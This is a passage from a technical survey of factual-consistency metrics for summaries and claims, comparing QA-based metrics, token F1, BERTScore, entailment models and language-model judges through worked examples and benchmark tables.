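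Token F1 is 0 for all ten pairs, so the average is 0 and the metric correctly rejects the claim. But only the five pairs about age have answers that contradict each other. The questions about place have two correct answers, which give the same location at different levels of detail. The answers to "When did MacPhail die?" are an age and a date, which nobody could compare without knowing when he was born.

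The two questions beginning with "Who" contain an inherited error, a false detail copied from the claim. Nobody in the evidence died at 92, so the answering model correctly returns no answer. The resulting 0 rightly counts against the claim, but the metric assigns it to "MacPhail", which is the correct name.

Token F1 would therefore give "Where did MacPhail die?" the same score of 0 if the claim had left out his age and contained no error. If that were the only question, the metric would reject a true claim.

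Better answers can produce the opposite mistake. An introductory slide by Yang and colleagues shows the same claim with three cleaner questions:

| Question | Claim's answer | Evidence's answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who passed away at home? | Lee MacPhail | MacPhail | 0.67 |
| How old was MacPhail when he died? | 92 | 95 | 0 |
| Where did MacPhail die? | at his home | Delray Beach, Florida, at his home | 0.67 |

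These questions don't repeat each other, and the answers from both texts are what a person would expect. The average is 0.44, far above 0.06, so the false claim would now pass under token F1. The original ten questions led to the right verdict partly because the answers about place happened not to overlap and half the questions were about the age.

The trained model handles the example better. It converts the claim, each question and each pair of answers into vectors, then calculates a weight for each question:

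aⱼ = softmax of W₃ tanh(W₁F_C + W₂F_Qⱼ)

F_C is the vector for the claim, F_Qⱼ is the vector for question j, and the W terms are learned parameters. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The model then takes a weighted average of the answer-pair vectors, and a final layer uses it to predict whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.

In the caption of their conference poster, Yang and colleagues point out that the model gives more weight to the discrepancy in age even though every pair contains different words. However, the formula for the weights doesn't include the answers, so the weights reflect how important each question appears for this claim and not whether its answers agree. The repeated questions confirm this, since both copies of "Where did MacPhail die?" have a weight of 4.29% although the claim's answer is "at his home" for one and "his home"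 for the other. A user who assumes that the question with the largest weight shows where the error is could therefore be misled when that question has matching answers.

The weights also contributed little to accuracy. Without them, a model given the claim, the questions and the answer pairs reached 72.9% instead of 73.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Learning to judge the answers brought most of the improvement.

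### Errors that begin in the questions

The questions generated for the claim about Gordon have more serious problems. The claim lists him as 7th in Major League Baseball (MLB) history in double plays, a type of defensive play, but the evidence lists him as sixth. Six of the ten questions name people who appear in neither the claim nor the evidence, including Babe Ruth twice. The answering model sometimes answered despite the wrong name. For "What rank is Cabrera listed in MLB history in double plays?" it returned "sixth", which contradicts the claim's "7th" and helped the trained model reject the claim. A stricter answering model would have returned nothing, because the evidence doesn't mention Cabrera.

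All ten pairs again have a token F1 of 0, but here correcting the claim would not raise the score on the central question, because "6th" and "sixth" share no words. A trained comparison or an entailment model could score these answers as equivalent, but neither could make a question about Babe Ruth relevant to Gordon.

Some failures occur when the model answers the question, before any answers are compared. Yang and colleagues describe a passage that calls a member of the Weber family the eldest of three children. When asked how many siblings he had, the model answered "three", because it could only copy phrases from the text and "two" did not appear there. If a claim correctly said "two", even a perfect comparison would mark it as wrong.

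Embedding similarity has a related weakness, which *Robusto-2* (2026) describes in a study of answers about driving scenes. A low cosine similarity can mean that two answers contradict each other or that they are about different things. The study therefore replaced the embedding score with a language model that first decides whether two answers are comparable and judges agreement only if they are. In the MacPhail example, where one answer to "When did MacPhail die?" is an age and the other is a date, the first step should exclude the pair instead of counting it as a mismatch.

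### Comparing the methods on labelled answer pairs

Fool Me Twice tests answer comparison only through the final verdict on each claim. Deutsch and Roth tested it directly in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. One author read 600 pairs of answers and marked whether the two meant the same thing in context. The pairs came from FEQA and QAEval. QAEval tests whether a summary covers the right content by generating questions from a human-written reference and answering them from the summary. The summaries came from TAC 2008 and SummEval, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries with expert ratings.

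Each sample contains 200 pairs. The figures are the percentage of pairs that a method classified correctly at its best threshold.

| Method | FEQA, SummEval | QAEval, SummEval | QAEval, TAC 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | 56.5% | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| Exact match | 76.0% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| Token F1 | 91.0% | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| BERTScore | 82.5% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| LERC | 88.5% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

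Only the first column concerns factual consistency. Token F1 scored highest there, but it led LERC, the trained comparison model from *MOCHA*, by only five pairs, and Deutsch and Roth found no statistically significant difference. BERTScore was 17 pairs behind token F1. The summaries' copied wording favours token F1 here.

On QAEval's questions for SummEval, the two answers come from texts with different authors, and LERC had a clear advantage. Token F1 and BERTScore were only one point better than calling every pair equivalent. Exact match did no better than that baseline, and its best threshold seems to have accepted every pair. Deutsch and Roth also report squared error, which is the share of mistakes when scores are 0 or 1. Taken at face value, their figure means exact match was wrong on 46% of these pairs.

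These accuracies are slightly inflated because each threshold was chosen to work best on the same 200 pairs used to measure accuracy. The score distributions explain the differences between methods. Token F1 failed mostly on equivalent phrases with no words in common. BERTScore's scores for equivalent and different phrases overlapped, while LERC separated the two groups most clearly.

All the comparison methods have trouble with answer pairs that take world knowledge to match. "EU" and "European Union" scored 0.73 with BERTScore and 0.84 with LERC, on scales that run from about 0 to 1. "Emergency responders" and "paramedics" scored 0.20 and 0.67. "Luis Enrique's side" and "Barcelona", which refer to the same football club, scored only 0.40 and 0.18.

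### A better comparison with almost the same final score

Deutsch and Roth then ran FEQA with each of the four methods and compared its scores with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.20 for every method, on all three correlation coefficients they used. Token F1 gave the highest values, slightly ahead of LERC. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs and doesn't use questions, reached 0.19 to 0.25. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially altered sentences, reached 0.29 to 0.36.

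Token F1 classified 91% of FEQA's answer pairs correctly, yet FEQA's final scores barely correlated with the human ratings. The main causes must therefore lie outside the comparison step, such as in the choice of questions, the answers from the article, or the averaging.

Another version of QAEval skips the comparison and counts a question as correctly answered whenever the summary contains an answer. On SummEval, its correlation with human ratings of individual summaries was 0.26, the same as when BERTScore compares the answers and slightly higher than with LERC (0.24), token F1 (0.22) or exact match (0.19). The summaries had an average consistency rating of 4.7 out of 5, so the answers they contained were usually right and a comparison had few errors to detect.

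By contrast, comparing answers helped on TAC 2008, where the answering model performed poorly. The benefit was clearest in ranking whole summarization systems. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.63 without answer comparison and 0.68 with token F1, BERTScore or LERC. Exact match had the highest correlation, 0.74, although it was the least accurate method on single pairs of answers. Its mistakes apparently affected all systems to a similar degree, so they changed the scores more than the ranking.

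### Changing one part of QAFactEval

Fabbri and colleagues started from the best version of QAFactEval and replaced one component at a time. They measured balanced accuracy on the validation data of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues brought together, using 80% of the data to set thresholds and the rest for testing. With everything else fixed, the comparison methods gave these results:

| Comparison | Balanced accuracy |
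|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% |
| Token F1 | 71.7% |
| LERC, original version | 71.8% |
| Answerability alone | 73.3% |
| LERC built on RoBERTa-large | 77.3% |
| LERC built on a model pre-trained with questions | 77.5% |

With answerability alone, a question scores 1 if the answering model finds any answer in the article and 0 if it doesn't. The other methods also give unanswerable questions a 0, but they compare the answers to the remaining questions. Adding token F1 to the answerability test lowered the result by 1.6 points, so it must have penalised correct but reworded answers often enough to outweigh the wrong answers it caught. The original LERC did no better, which shows that a trained comparison doesn't always improve the result. LERC became useful when Fabbri and colleagues replaced its small language model with a larger one.

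The wording of the questions helps explain why answerability does so well alone. About 80% of the words in the questions from QAFactEval's generator also appear in the summary, so the questions often repeat other details of the claim. If one of those details is false, the question may have no answer in the source. For example, "Who died at the age of 92?" may be unanswerable if the age is wrong, and the metric then detects the error without comparing any answers.

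Other components mattered about as much as the comparison did:

| Component | Weakest alternative tested | Balanced accuracy | Loss from 77.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected spans | Names only | 66.4% | 11.1 points |
| Question generator | T5-base trained on SQuAD | 67.0% | 10.5 points |
| Handling of unanswerable questions | No filter and no automatic 0 | 67.4% | 10.1 points |
| Answer comparison | Exact match | 68.4% | 9.1 points |
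| Answering model | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7% | 1.8 points |

Each summary contains only about three names, which is too few to cover its content, while the other ways of selecting spans found more than ten. The weakest question generator changed the wording most, with about 47% of the words in its questions not appearing in the summary, and some of its questions contained invented details.

The answering model had a small effect partly because Fabbri and colleagues changed only the model that supplied the answer. In every test they used the same model, Electra-large, to decide whether a question had an answer, and this decision was the most important part of the answering step. Removing just the automatic 0 for unanswerable questions lowered performance by 5.4 points, and removing just the filter lowered it by 3.7.

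These tests change one part of an already optimised pipeline, so they don't show how well token F1 would work with another generator's questions. Fabbri and colleagues also chose the best combination using the same validation data, and they give no error margins for the individual results. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, which is much less likely for differences of nine or ten.

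### Q² with and without entailment

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on two dialogue systems, dodecaDialogue and MemNet, whose replies are supposed to draw on a sentence from Wikipedia. They selected 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent replies from each system, then ran the full metric and a version that compares answers only by token F1.

| System and replies | Questions with an answer in the source | Average score, token F1 only | Average score, with entailment |
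|---|---|---|---|
| dodecaDialogue, inconsistent | 45% | 0.159 | 0.238 |
| dodecaDialogue, consistent | 85% | 0.516 | 0.696 |
| MemNet, inconsistent | 38% | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| MemNet, consistent | 90% | 0.661 | 0.756 |

Entailment raised the scores of consistent replies more than those of inconsistent ones. For dodecaDialogue, the gap between the two grew from 0.36 with token F1 to 0.46 with entailment. Answerability alone also separates the groups well. If every answerable question scored 1, the gap would be about 0.40 for dodecaDialogue and about 0.52 for MemNet, where token F1 gives a slightly larger gap of 0.54. These estimates are approximate because the answerability percentages are calculated over questions, while the scores are averaged over replies.

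With a threshold of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the 600 replies correctly, compared with 73.1% for the version without entailment. With entailment, the metric accepted about 38 more of the consistent replies, but it also accepted about 13 more of the inconsistent ones. Entailment mainly stopped the metric from rejecting consistent replies that used different words.

Some of that advantage may come from the threshold of 0.5, which Honovich and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Token F1 gives lower scores overall, so a lower threshold might have suited it better. An entailment model applied to the whole reply, without any questions, reached 65.3%. Both versions of Q² did better, which suggests that the questions contributed more than the choice of comparison method did.

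On other data, the benefit of entailment depended on what Honovich and colleagues measured:

- **Simulated systems.** They mixed consistent and inconsistent replies to imitate systems with error rates from 5% to 25%. The average correlation between a system's score and its true ranking was 0.98 with entailment and 0.97 without. BERTScore reached 0.85 and word overlap 0.88.
- **Topical-Chat.** On 260 replies from this collection, the correlation with human ratings of how well a reply used its source was 0.47 with entailment and 0.41 without.

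Averaging over hundreds of replies leaves little for a better comparison to improve, while the difference is visible on single replies.

A third test used Dialogue NLI, in which a sentence describes a speaker and the metric is used to judge whether a later remark is consistent with it. Q² reached 74.5%, and its entailment model alone reached 67.4%. Honovich and colleagues did not report a version of Q² with token F1 for this test.

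They also replaced the question generator and the answering model with smaller ones. The correlations for simulated systems barely changed, but the average scores did. The smaller question generator narrowed the gap between dodecaDialogue's consistent and inconsistent replies from 0.46 to 0.40. The smaller answering model raised scores for all four groups, and most for the inconsistent replies, probably because it more often found an answer where it should have found none.

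The question filter can be changed separately from the answer comparison. *TRUE* uses a version of Q² that keeps the entailment step but loosens the filter. It keeps a question if the token F1 between the claim's two answers reaches a threshold, rather than requiring them to be identical, so a small difference in phrasing no longer removes a usable question.

### When the comparison decides the result

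When the evidence contains no answer to a question, every comparison method scores that question 0, so the choice of method makes no difference. This happens with details the evidence doesn't mention and with many inherited errors. On data with many such cases, a reliable test of whether questions are answerable can do as well as token F1.

When a question leaves out the false detail and the source gives a different answer, detecting the error depends on comparing the answers. Honovich and colleagues give an example in which a dialogue system's source described the giant panda as a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", but the system replied that pandas are "reliant on vulnerable species". Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?" and extracted the answer "conservation" from the source. Because the source answers the question, only a comparison with "vulnerable species" can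 reveal the error.

Fool Me Twice should favour a better method of comparing answers. Its rules exclude claims that the evidence can't settle, so every false claim conflicts with something in the evidence. True claims are often reworded, which leads token F1 to reject them. Most SummEval summaries are correct and copy their source, and a better method made little difference there.

Language models now make comparing answers easier than it was for the metrics of 2020 and 2021. *EnronQA* (2025), a set of questions about emails, gave a model the email and the question and had it decide whether two answers matched. An author checked 200 of its decisions and disagreed with four. The model compared a correct answer with another system's answer, but the task is the same as comparing the answer from a claim with the answer from the evidence.

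This kind of work has moved away from token F1 because the score depends on phrasing. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), changing only the answering instructions raised one model's average token F1 on a test of long conversations from 18.7% to 52.9%. *ListQA* (2026) found that a language-model judge accepted some answers that word overlap penalized, such as "title game" for "championship game", and rejected some that overlap had credited, such as answers with a wrong year.

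A judge of this quality would match "6th" with "sixth" and could set aside the answers about where MacPhail died. It would not correct a question that names the wrong baseball player or add a question about a detail the generator missed.

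## Agreement with human judgments

On most labelled datasets, the best QA-based metrics and entailment models agree with human judgments more closely than token F1 or BERTScore does. However, the ranking changes from one dataset to another, and differences within one type of metric are often larger than those between types. None of the benchmark comparisons below includes QUALS, which Nan and colleagues checked against QAGS instead of human labels.

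### What the annotators labelled

Most of these studies reuse the same few collections of labelled summaries. *TRUE* converted the labels in each to a single yes or no per summary, which shows how much the collections differ:

| Collection | Annotators | What they judged | Summaries counted as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | Three crowd workers | Each sentence, yes or no | 48.1% |
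| QAGS, XSum | Three crowd workers | Each sentence, yes or no | 48.5% |
| SummEval, CNN/DailyMail | Three experts | The whole summary, from 1 to 5 | 81.6% |
| FRANK, both datasets | Three annotators | Each sentence, with the type of error | 33.2% |
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | Three annotators | Unsupported passages | 10.2% |

The conversion is strict. A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5.

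For QAGS, Wang and colleagues told the crowd workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent and sentences copied from the article as consistent. Some "inconsistent" labels therefore reflect bad grammar. This may help likelihood-based metrics match the labels, because ungrammatical text is improbable whatever the article says.

The labels also contain mistakes. *TRUE* reports a manual check of 80 examples on which its three best metrics all disagreed with the label, and the label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 were mislabeled. At that rate, a perfect metric would appear to be wrong on one example in ten.

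### The original QAGS result

Wang and colleagues compared QAGS with older metrics on the summaries they had labelled. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.287 | 0.132 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.177 | 0.090 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.241 | 0.089 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| BERTScore | 0.276 | 0.025 |
| QAGS | 0.545 | 0.175 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU-1 counts shared single words.

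QAGS's lead on CNN/DailyMail is too large to be due to chance. On XSum, its correlation with human judgments is 0.175, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.30, so it may be no better there than ROUGE-1.

The comparison also gave QAGS an advantage because it used the article, as the annotators did, while ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore compared each summary with the journalist's reference. Fabbri and colleagues later scored the same data with a version of BERTScore that uses the article. Its correlations were 0.53 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.21 on XSum, about the same as QAGS's. This version also takes its embeddings from a different model, so using the article may not explain the whole change in correlation.

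Wang and colleagues also varied the number of questions and the answering model in QAGS. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation was 0.41 with 10 questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. A better answering model didn't raise the correlation. Of the three models tested, the one most accurate on SQuAD 2.0 gave 0.51, and the least accurate gave 0.55.

### QUALS was compared with QAGS, not with people

Nan and colleagues scored the same BART-large summaries with QUALS and with their own version of QAGS. They sorted the summaries by QUALS score, divided them into 10 equal groups, and plotted the average QAGS score of each group. The averages tended to rise with QUALS on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and the trend was the same with 100 groups. Within each of the 100 groups, QAGS scores had a standard deviation of about 0.187 on XSum and 0.127 on CNN/DailyMail.

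A plot of averages hides this spread. The CNN/DailyMail test set has 11,490 articles, so each of the 100 groups holds about 115 summaries. The average of 115 scores has a standard error of 0.127 ÷ √115, or 0.012, so even a weak relationship would produce a fairly smooth upward curve.

Suppose, with invented averages, that ten groups rise in equal steps from 0.70 to 0.90. The plot would show a perfectly straight line. The averages themselves have a standard deviation of 0.064, so the correlation between a summary's group and its QAGS score would be

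r = 0.064 ÷ √(0.064² + 0.127²) = 0.45

If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a summary would score lower on QAGS than one from the group below it about 45% of the time.

Even a close match with QAGS would leave open how well QUALS matches people. If QUALS correlates with QAGS at r₁, and QAGS correlates with human labels at r₂, the correlation between QUALS and human labels can lie anywhere in the range

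r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If the correlation between QUALS and QAGS (r₁) were 0.8, a hypothetical value, and QAGS's correlation with human judgments (r₂) were the 0.545 measured on CNN/DailyMail, then QUALS's correlation with human judgments could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.94. QUALS and QAGS may also make the same mistakes, because Nan and colleagues built both question generators from BART-large and trained them on NewsQA.

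Nan and colleagues argue that a rising trend is enough, since their training method uses only the ranking of QUALS scores. This is reasonable for picking the best or worst third of a large dataset. But the method also picks the lowest-scoring of six summaries of the same article, and averages over different articles don't test that choice. Yang and colleagues tested QUALS against human labels and found an accuracy of 56.0%, but they used short claims about Wikipedia pages instead of summaries.

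### Six datasets of labelled summaries

Fabbri and colleagues compared QAFactEval with many other metrics on SummaC, Laban and colleagues' benchmark of six datasets. They set each metric's threshold on validation data and measured balanced accuracy on the test data. Among these datasets, CGS contains pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, and XSF is the XSum collection by Maynez and colleagues. Polytope and FactCC contain CNN/DailyMail summaries.

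| Dataset | QAFactEval | Entailment model (MNLI) | BARTScore | QuestEval | BERTScore variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS | 75.1 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| XSF | 63.1 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Polytope | 79.8 | 77.3 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| FactCC | 84.1 | 89.8 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 57.9 |
| SummEval | 80.9 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 67.4 |
| FRANK | 83.9 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 71.9 |
| Average | 77.8 | 75.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 65.4 |

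The entailment model compares each summary sentence with every article sentence and keeps the highest probability of entailment. The BERTScore variant takes its embeddings from an entailment model and averages the scores of the three best-matching article sentences.

Of the metrics in the table, BARTScore is the most similar to QUALS. It is the log-likelihood of the summary under a BART model, given the article. Unlike QUALS, it does not generate questions or subtract a second log-likelihood.

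QAFactEval leads the entailment model by 2.1 points but leads QuestEval, the other QA-based metric, by 9.6. Entailment models vary almost as much, and one that Fabbri and colleagues tested, DocNLI, reached only 68.5%. The choice of implementation matters more here than the choice between questions and entailment. Combining QAFactEval with entailment scores, and fitting the combination to labelled validation data, produced the only average that beat earlier metrics at a 99% confidence level, 79.5%.

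The BERTScore variant has the lowest average in the table but leads on XSF by 5.7 points. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that a token-level score suits XSF because annotators made its labels by marking words.

They also calculated correlations with the human scores, separately for each news dataset:

| Metric | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | FRANK, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
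| QAFactEval | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Entailment model (MNLI) | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| BARTScore | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| QuestEval | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore variant | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

BARTScore has the highest correlation of all the metrics on the QAGS summaries from CNN/DailyMail and the lowest on those from XSum. This gap is more likely due to rewording than to the model's training. CNN/DailyMail summaries mostly repeat the article, so an improbable word is often an error, whereas XSum summaries reword more and contain many improbable words that are correct. Fabbri and colleagues used a version of BARTScore trained to write CNN/DailyMail summaries, but *TRUE* found the same pattern with a version trained on paraphrases (AUC of 0.809 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.538 on XSum).

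### AUC on summaries, dialogue and paraphrases

*TRUE* covers dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases as well as summaries. The table shows AUC for some of its eleven datasets. The average covers nine of the eleven, because one of the entailment metrics was trained on data from the other two.

| Metric | SummEval | Maynez and colleagues | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | BEGIN | PAWS | Average |
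|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.614 | 0.462 | 0.638 | 0.511 | 0.864 | 0.511 | 0.638 |
| BERTScore | 0.772 | 0.628 | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.714 |
| QuestEval | 0.701 | 0.653 | 0.642 | 0.563 | 0.841 | 0.692 | 0.714 |
| BARTScore | 0.735 | 0.609 | 0.809 | 0.538 | 0.863 | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| Q² | 0.788 | 0.687 | 0.835 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.897 | 0.807 |
| Entailment model (ANLI) | 0.805 | 0.779 | 0.821 | 0.838 | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.815 |

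Q² and the entailment model have nearly the same average score, and QuestEval does no better than BERTScore. Q² and the entailment model lead partly because of their size, as both use a model with 11 billion parameters. A smaller version of the entailment model averaged 0.768, which is still higher than BERTScore's average.

BEGIN and PAWS show how much a metric's agreement with human judgments depends on the choice of examples. BEGIN contains dialogue replies and counts off-topic and generic ones as inconsistent. Those replies share few words with the source passage, so token F1 and BERTScore do better than Q². PAWS contains sentence pairs that use nearly the same words, so token F1 performs close to chance. In one pair, the first sentence says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks with Michael Beinhorn on drums, and the second swaps the two names.

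Token F1 has an AUC of 0.761 on FRANK, which looks strong compared with its results on the QAGS summaries. But FRANK pools the two news datasets, so a metric can get a high AUC partly by separating one dataset's summaries from the other's.

Averaging the scores of Q² and two entailment metrics raised the AUC to 0.860. In most of the cases where this average corrected a mistake, only one of the three metrics had been wrong, so question-based and entailment metrics evidently miss different errors.

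### BERTScore against the source

*Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* (Fischer, Remus and Biemann, 2022) found BERTScore to be the best of seven methods on XSum. The first two columns below give Pearson correlations with human labels. The last column is based on 373 cases in which a metric must score a correct sentence above an incorrect one.

| Method | XSum | SummEval | Correct sentence scored higher |
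|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.17 | 77.5% |
| Most similar source sentence | 0.39 | 0.24 | 69.7% |
| Entailment | 0.37 | 0.22 | 88.5% |
| QA-based | 0.23 | 0.13 | 71.9% |

Fischer and colleagues developed their methods with the XSum data in mind, which partly explains why all four did worse on SummEval. Their QA-based metric was also weaker than it could have been because it used T5-base to write questions. Fabbri and colleagues tested five question generators, and the one built on T5-base performed worst.

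The second method matches each summary sentence to the most similar source sentence. Fischer and colleagues tried several similarity measures. On XSum, token F1 (0.39), cosine similarity (0.39) and BERTScore (0.37) gave almost the same correlation. On the task of choosing between two sentences, token F1 was right 56% of the time, cosine similarity 68% and BERTScore 70%.

On XSum, BERTScore was higher than the human score about 75% of the time. For example, it rated jail terms of four and seven years as 97% similar.

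### A trained verifier

Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ALIGNSCORE*, trained one model specifically to judge whether one text supports another. They converted 15 datasets for tasks such as entailment, question answering and fact-checking into 4.7 million pairs of texts. To score a claim, AlignScore splits the evidence into chunks of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences:

AlignScore = averageⱼ maxᵢ P(chunk i supports sentence j)

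Each sentence gets the probability from the chunk that supports it best. The larger version has 355 million parameters, slightly fewer than the model behind QUALS. The table shows AUC on SummaC, with two of the six datasets listed separately.

| Metric | SummEval | XSF | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, larger version | 0.917 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| QAFactEval | 0.881 | 0.661 | 0.838 |
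| BARTScore | 0.859 | 0.626 | 0.809 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.872 | 0.659 | 0.781 |
| QuestEval | 0.743 | 0.636 | 0.725 |
| BERTScore | 0.796 | 0.490 | 0.721 |
| Sentence embeddings (SimCSE) | 0.772 | 0.622 | 0.674 |
| Entailment model (MNLI) | 0.435 | 0.466 | 0.479 |

AlignScore's lead is consistent with the other results, but the rest of the ranking is not. ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, beats QuestEval and BERTScore. The entailment model does slightly worse than guessing, although a model trained on the same data came second in Fabbri and colleagues' table.

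### Why the rankings differ

ROUGE-2 performs well because many of the summaries copy from the article. Five of the six SummaC datasets consist wholly or partly of CNN/DailyMail summaries, which repeat much of the article, so a word pair missing from the article is a useful sign of an error. On XSF, where summaries reword the article, the AUC of ROUGE-2 falls from 0.872 to 0.659.

Agreement also depends on how annotators record errors. Fischer and colleagues give the example of the source "I love you" and the summary "I hate you". An annotator rating the summary from 1 to 5 would probably give it a 1 or a 2, but one marking unsupported words would mark only "hate", leaving two of three words correct and a score of about 67%. BERTScore averages over tokens, so one wrong word also lowers it only a little. This helps it match the share of correct words in Fischer and colleagues' XSum labels.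 When *TRUE* reduced labels from the same collection to a yes or no, the entailment model had an AUC of 0.779 and BERTScore had 0.628.

Fabbri and colleagues changed some labels for a similar reason. SummaC had counted Polytope summaries as inconsistent if they left out important content or included unnecessary content. Most of these summaries were copied from the article and contained no factual error, so Fabbri and colleagues relabelled them as consistent.

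Two metrics with the same name can also work differently. The entailment model that did well for Fabbri and colleagues compared single sentences. The one with an AUC of 0.479 probably took the whole article at once, which Laban and colleagues had found unreliable. Fischer and colleagues found the opposite on XSum, where entailment correlated with human labels at 0.37 with the whole article as input and at 0.15 with one sentence at a time. An XSum summary often combines facts from several sentences, so a single sentence may not be enough to support it.

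The ranking of metrics also changes with newer models. On the same 373 sentence pairs that Fischer and colleagues used, Wang and colleagues found that QAGS chose correctly in 72.1% of cases and an entailment model based on BERT in 64.1%. Two years later, the QA-based figure was still about 72%, but a stronger entailment model reached 88.5%, compared with 83.9% for crowd workers.

The choice of threshold affects accuracy but not AUC. On SummaC, BARTScore beats QuestEval by 0.084 in AUC but by only 0.7 points in balanced accuracy. Thresholds may not explain the whole difference, because the two figures come from studies that used slightly different versions of the benchmark.

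### Results from 2025 and 2026

The effect of a poor threshold is clearest in *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, November 2025), which collected 3,000 answers by five language models to questions from five datasets. Three people judged whether each answer matched the dataset's reference answer. The study therefore tests how well metrics compare two answers, not how well they detect whether a source document supports a claim.

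| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.00 |
| Entailment model | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| Entailment model plus word match | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The last method also checks whether the reference appears word for word in the answer. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which doesn't match this table.

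Balamurali and Cheng used a threshold of 0.5 for every metric, which is far too high for token F1 when a long answer is compared with a short reference. A ten-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 2 × 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or 0.18, and is rejected. The published figures imply that about 73% of the answers were correct, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using BERTScore. A threshold fitted to labelled data would have improved both similarity scores' accuracy.

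Another reason to be cautious about the BERTScore figure is that BLEURT, a different metric, has the same accuracy and correlation to within rounding. Balamurali and Cheng attribute this to converting scores into yes-or-no decisions, but two separate metrics would rarely make the same decisions on 3,000 answers.

The entailment model and GPT-4o also had the question as input, which BERTScore and token F1 did not. Having the question can change whether an answer is judged correct. For example, the reference answer to whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality is "yes". A model replied that both were American, which is correct but shares no word with the reference.

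A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written instructions to evaluate a text. A small one can fail completely. Balamurali and Cheng made Llama 3.1 8B answer with a single digit and no reasoning, and its decisions had no correlation with the human labels. Much stronger judges now exist. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, compared five of them with human judgments of factual consistency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. The human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61 on a similar scale. *DocScope* describes the task as largely saturated for the strongest models. It did not test QA-based metrics or embedding similarity on the same labels, so it doesn't show how far those metrics lag behind the judges.

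Questions remain useful as a way of organising a judge's work. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduces BinEval, which asks a language model a series of yes/no questions about a text. The questions come from a description of the task, whereas QAGS and QUALS generate theirs from the claim. For one criterion, such as factual consistency, the score is

S(x, y) = number of questions answered "yes" ÷ number of questions

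where x is the source and y is the text under evaluation. BinEval compares no answers and needs no similarity function.

On the QAGS data, BinEval had the best average rank correlation with the human labels. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, it only narrowly beat G-Eval, in which GPT-4 reasons about the text and then gives a single score. Separate questions therefore did only slightly better than one overall judgment on this test, but their answers also show which check failed, which a single score cannot.

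Other recent work still generates questions from the texts themselves. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) generates questions from both texts and uses each text to check the other. Human experts found that questions with mismatched answers corresponded more to errors that changed the meaning than to other errors, especially for names and relations. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use questions and answers in *LongSumEval* to evaluate summaries of long documents, where they say existing metrics still correlate weakly with human judgments.

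The QAGS labels from 2020 are still in use. *RubriX* (2026) presents a fast trained judge and tests it on data that include all 474 summaries, checking whether the article supports each summary as a whole. The labels have become a limited test of strong judges. For a judge with 90% accuracy on the 239 XSum summaries, the 95% interval is about ±4 points, and the crowd workers often disagreed about those summaries. The data have also been public for six years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

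## Tests on marked and planted errors

A metric can agree with human judgments without detecting factual errors. Inconsistent summaries often differ from consistent ones in other ways, such as rewording the article more, so a metric that is sensitive only to rewording will still rank many of them correctly. To test whether a metric detects the errors themselves, researchers either mark the wrong words in a summary and check whether the metric's low scores fall on those words, or plant an error in a correct text and compare the scores before and after.

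### Locating the wrong words

QA-based metrics score each span of a summary separately, so in principle they could show a reader where an error is. Kamoi and colleagues tested this for QuestEval and QAFactEval on two datasets, CLIFF and GD21, in which annotators had marked every unsupported word. They used 300 summaries from CLIFF, half from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail, and 46 XSum summaries from GD21.

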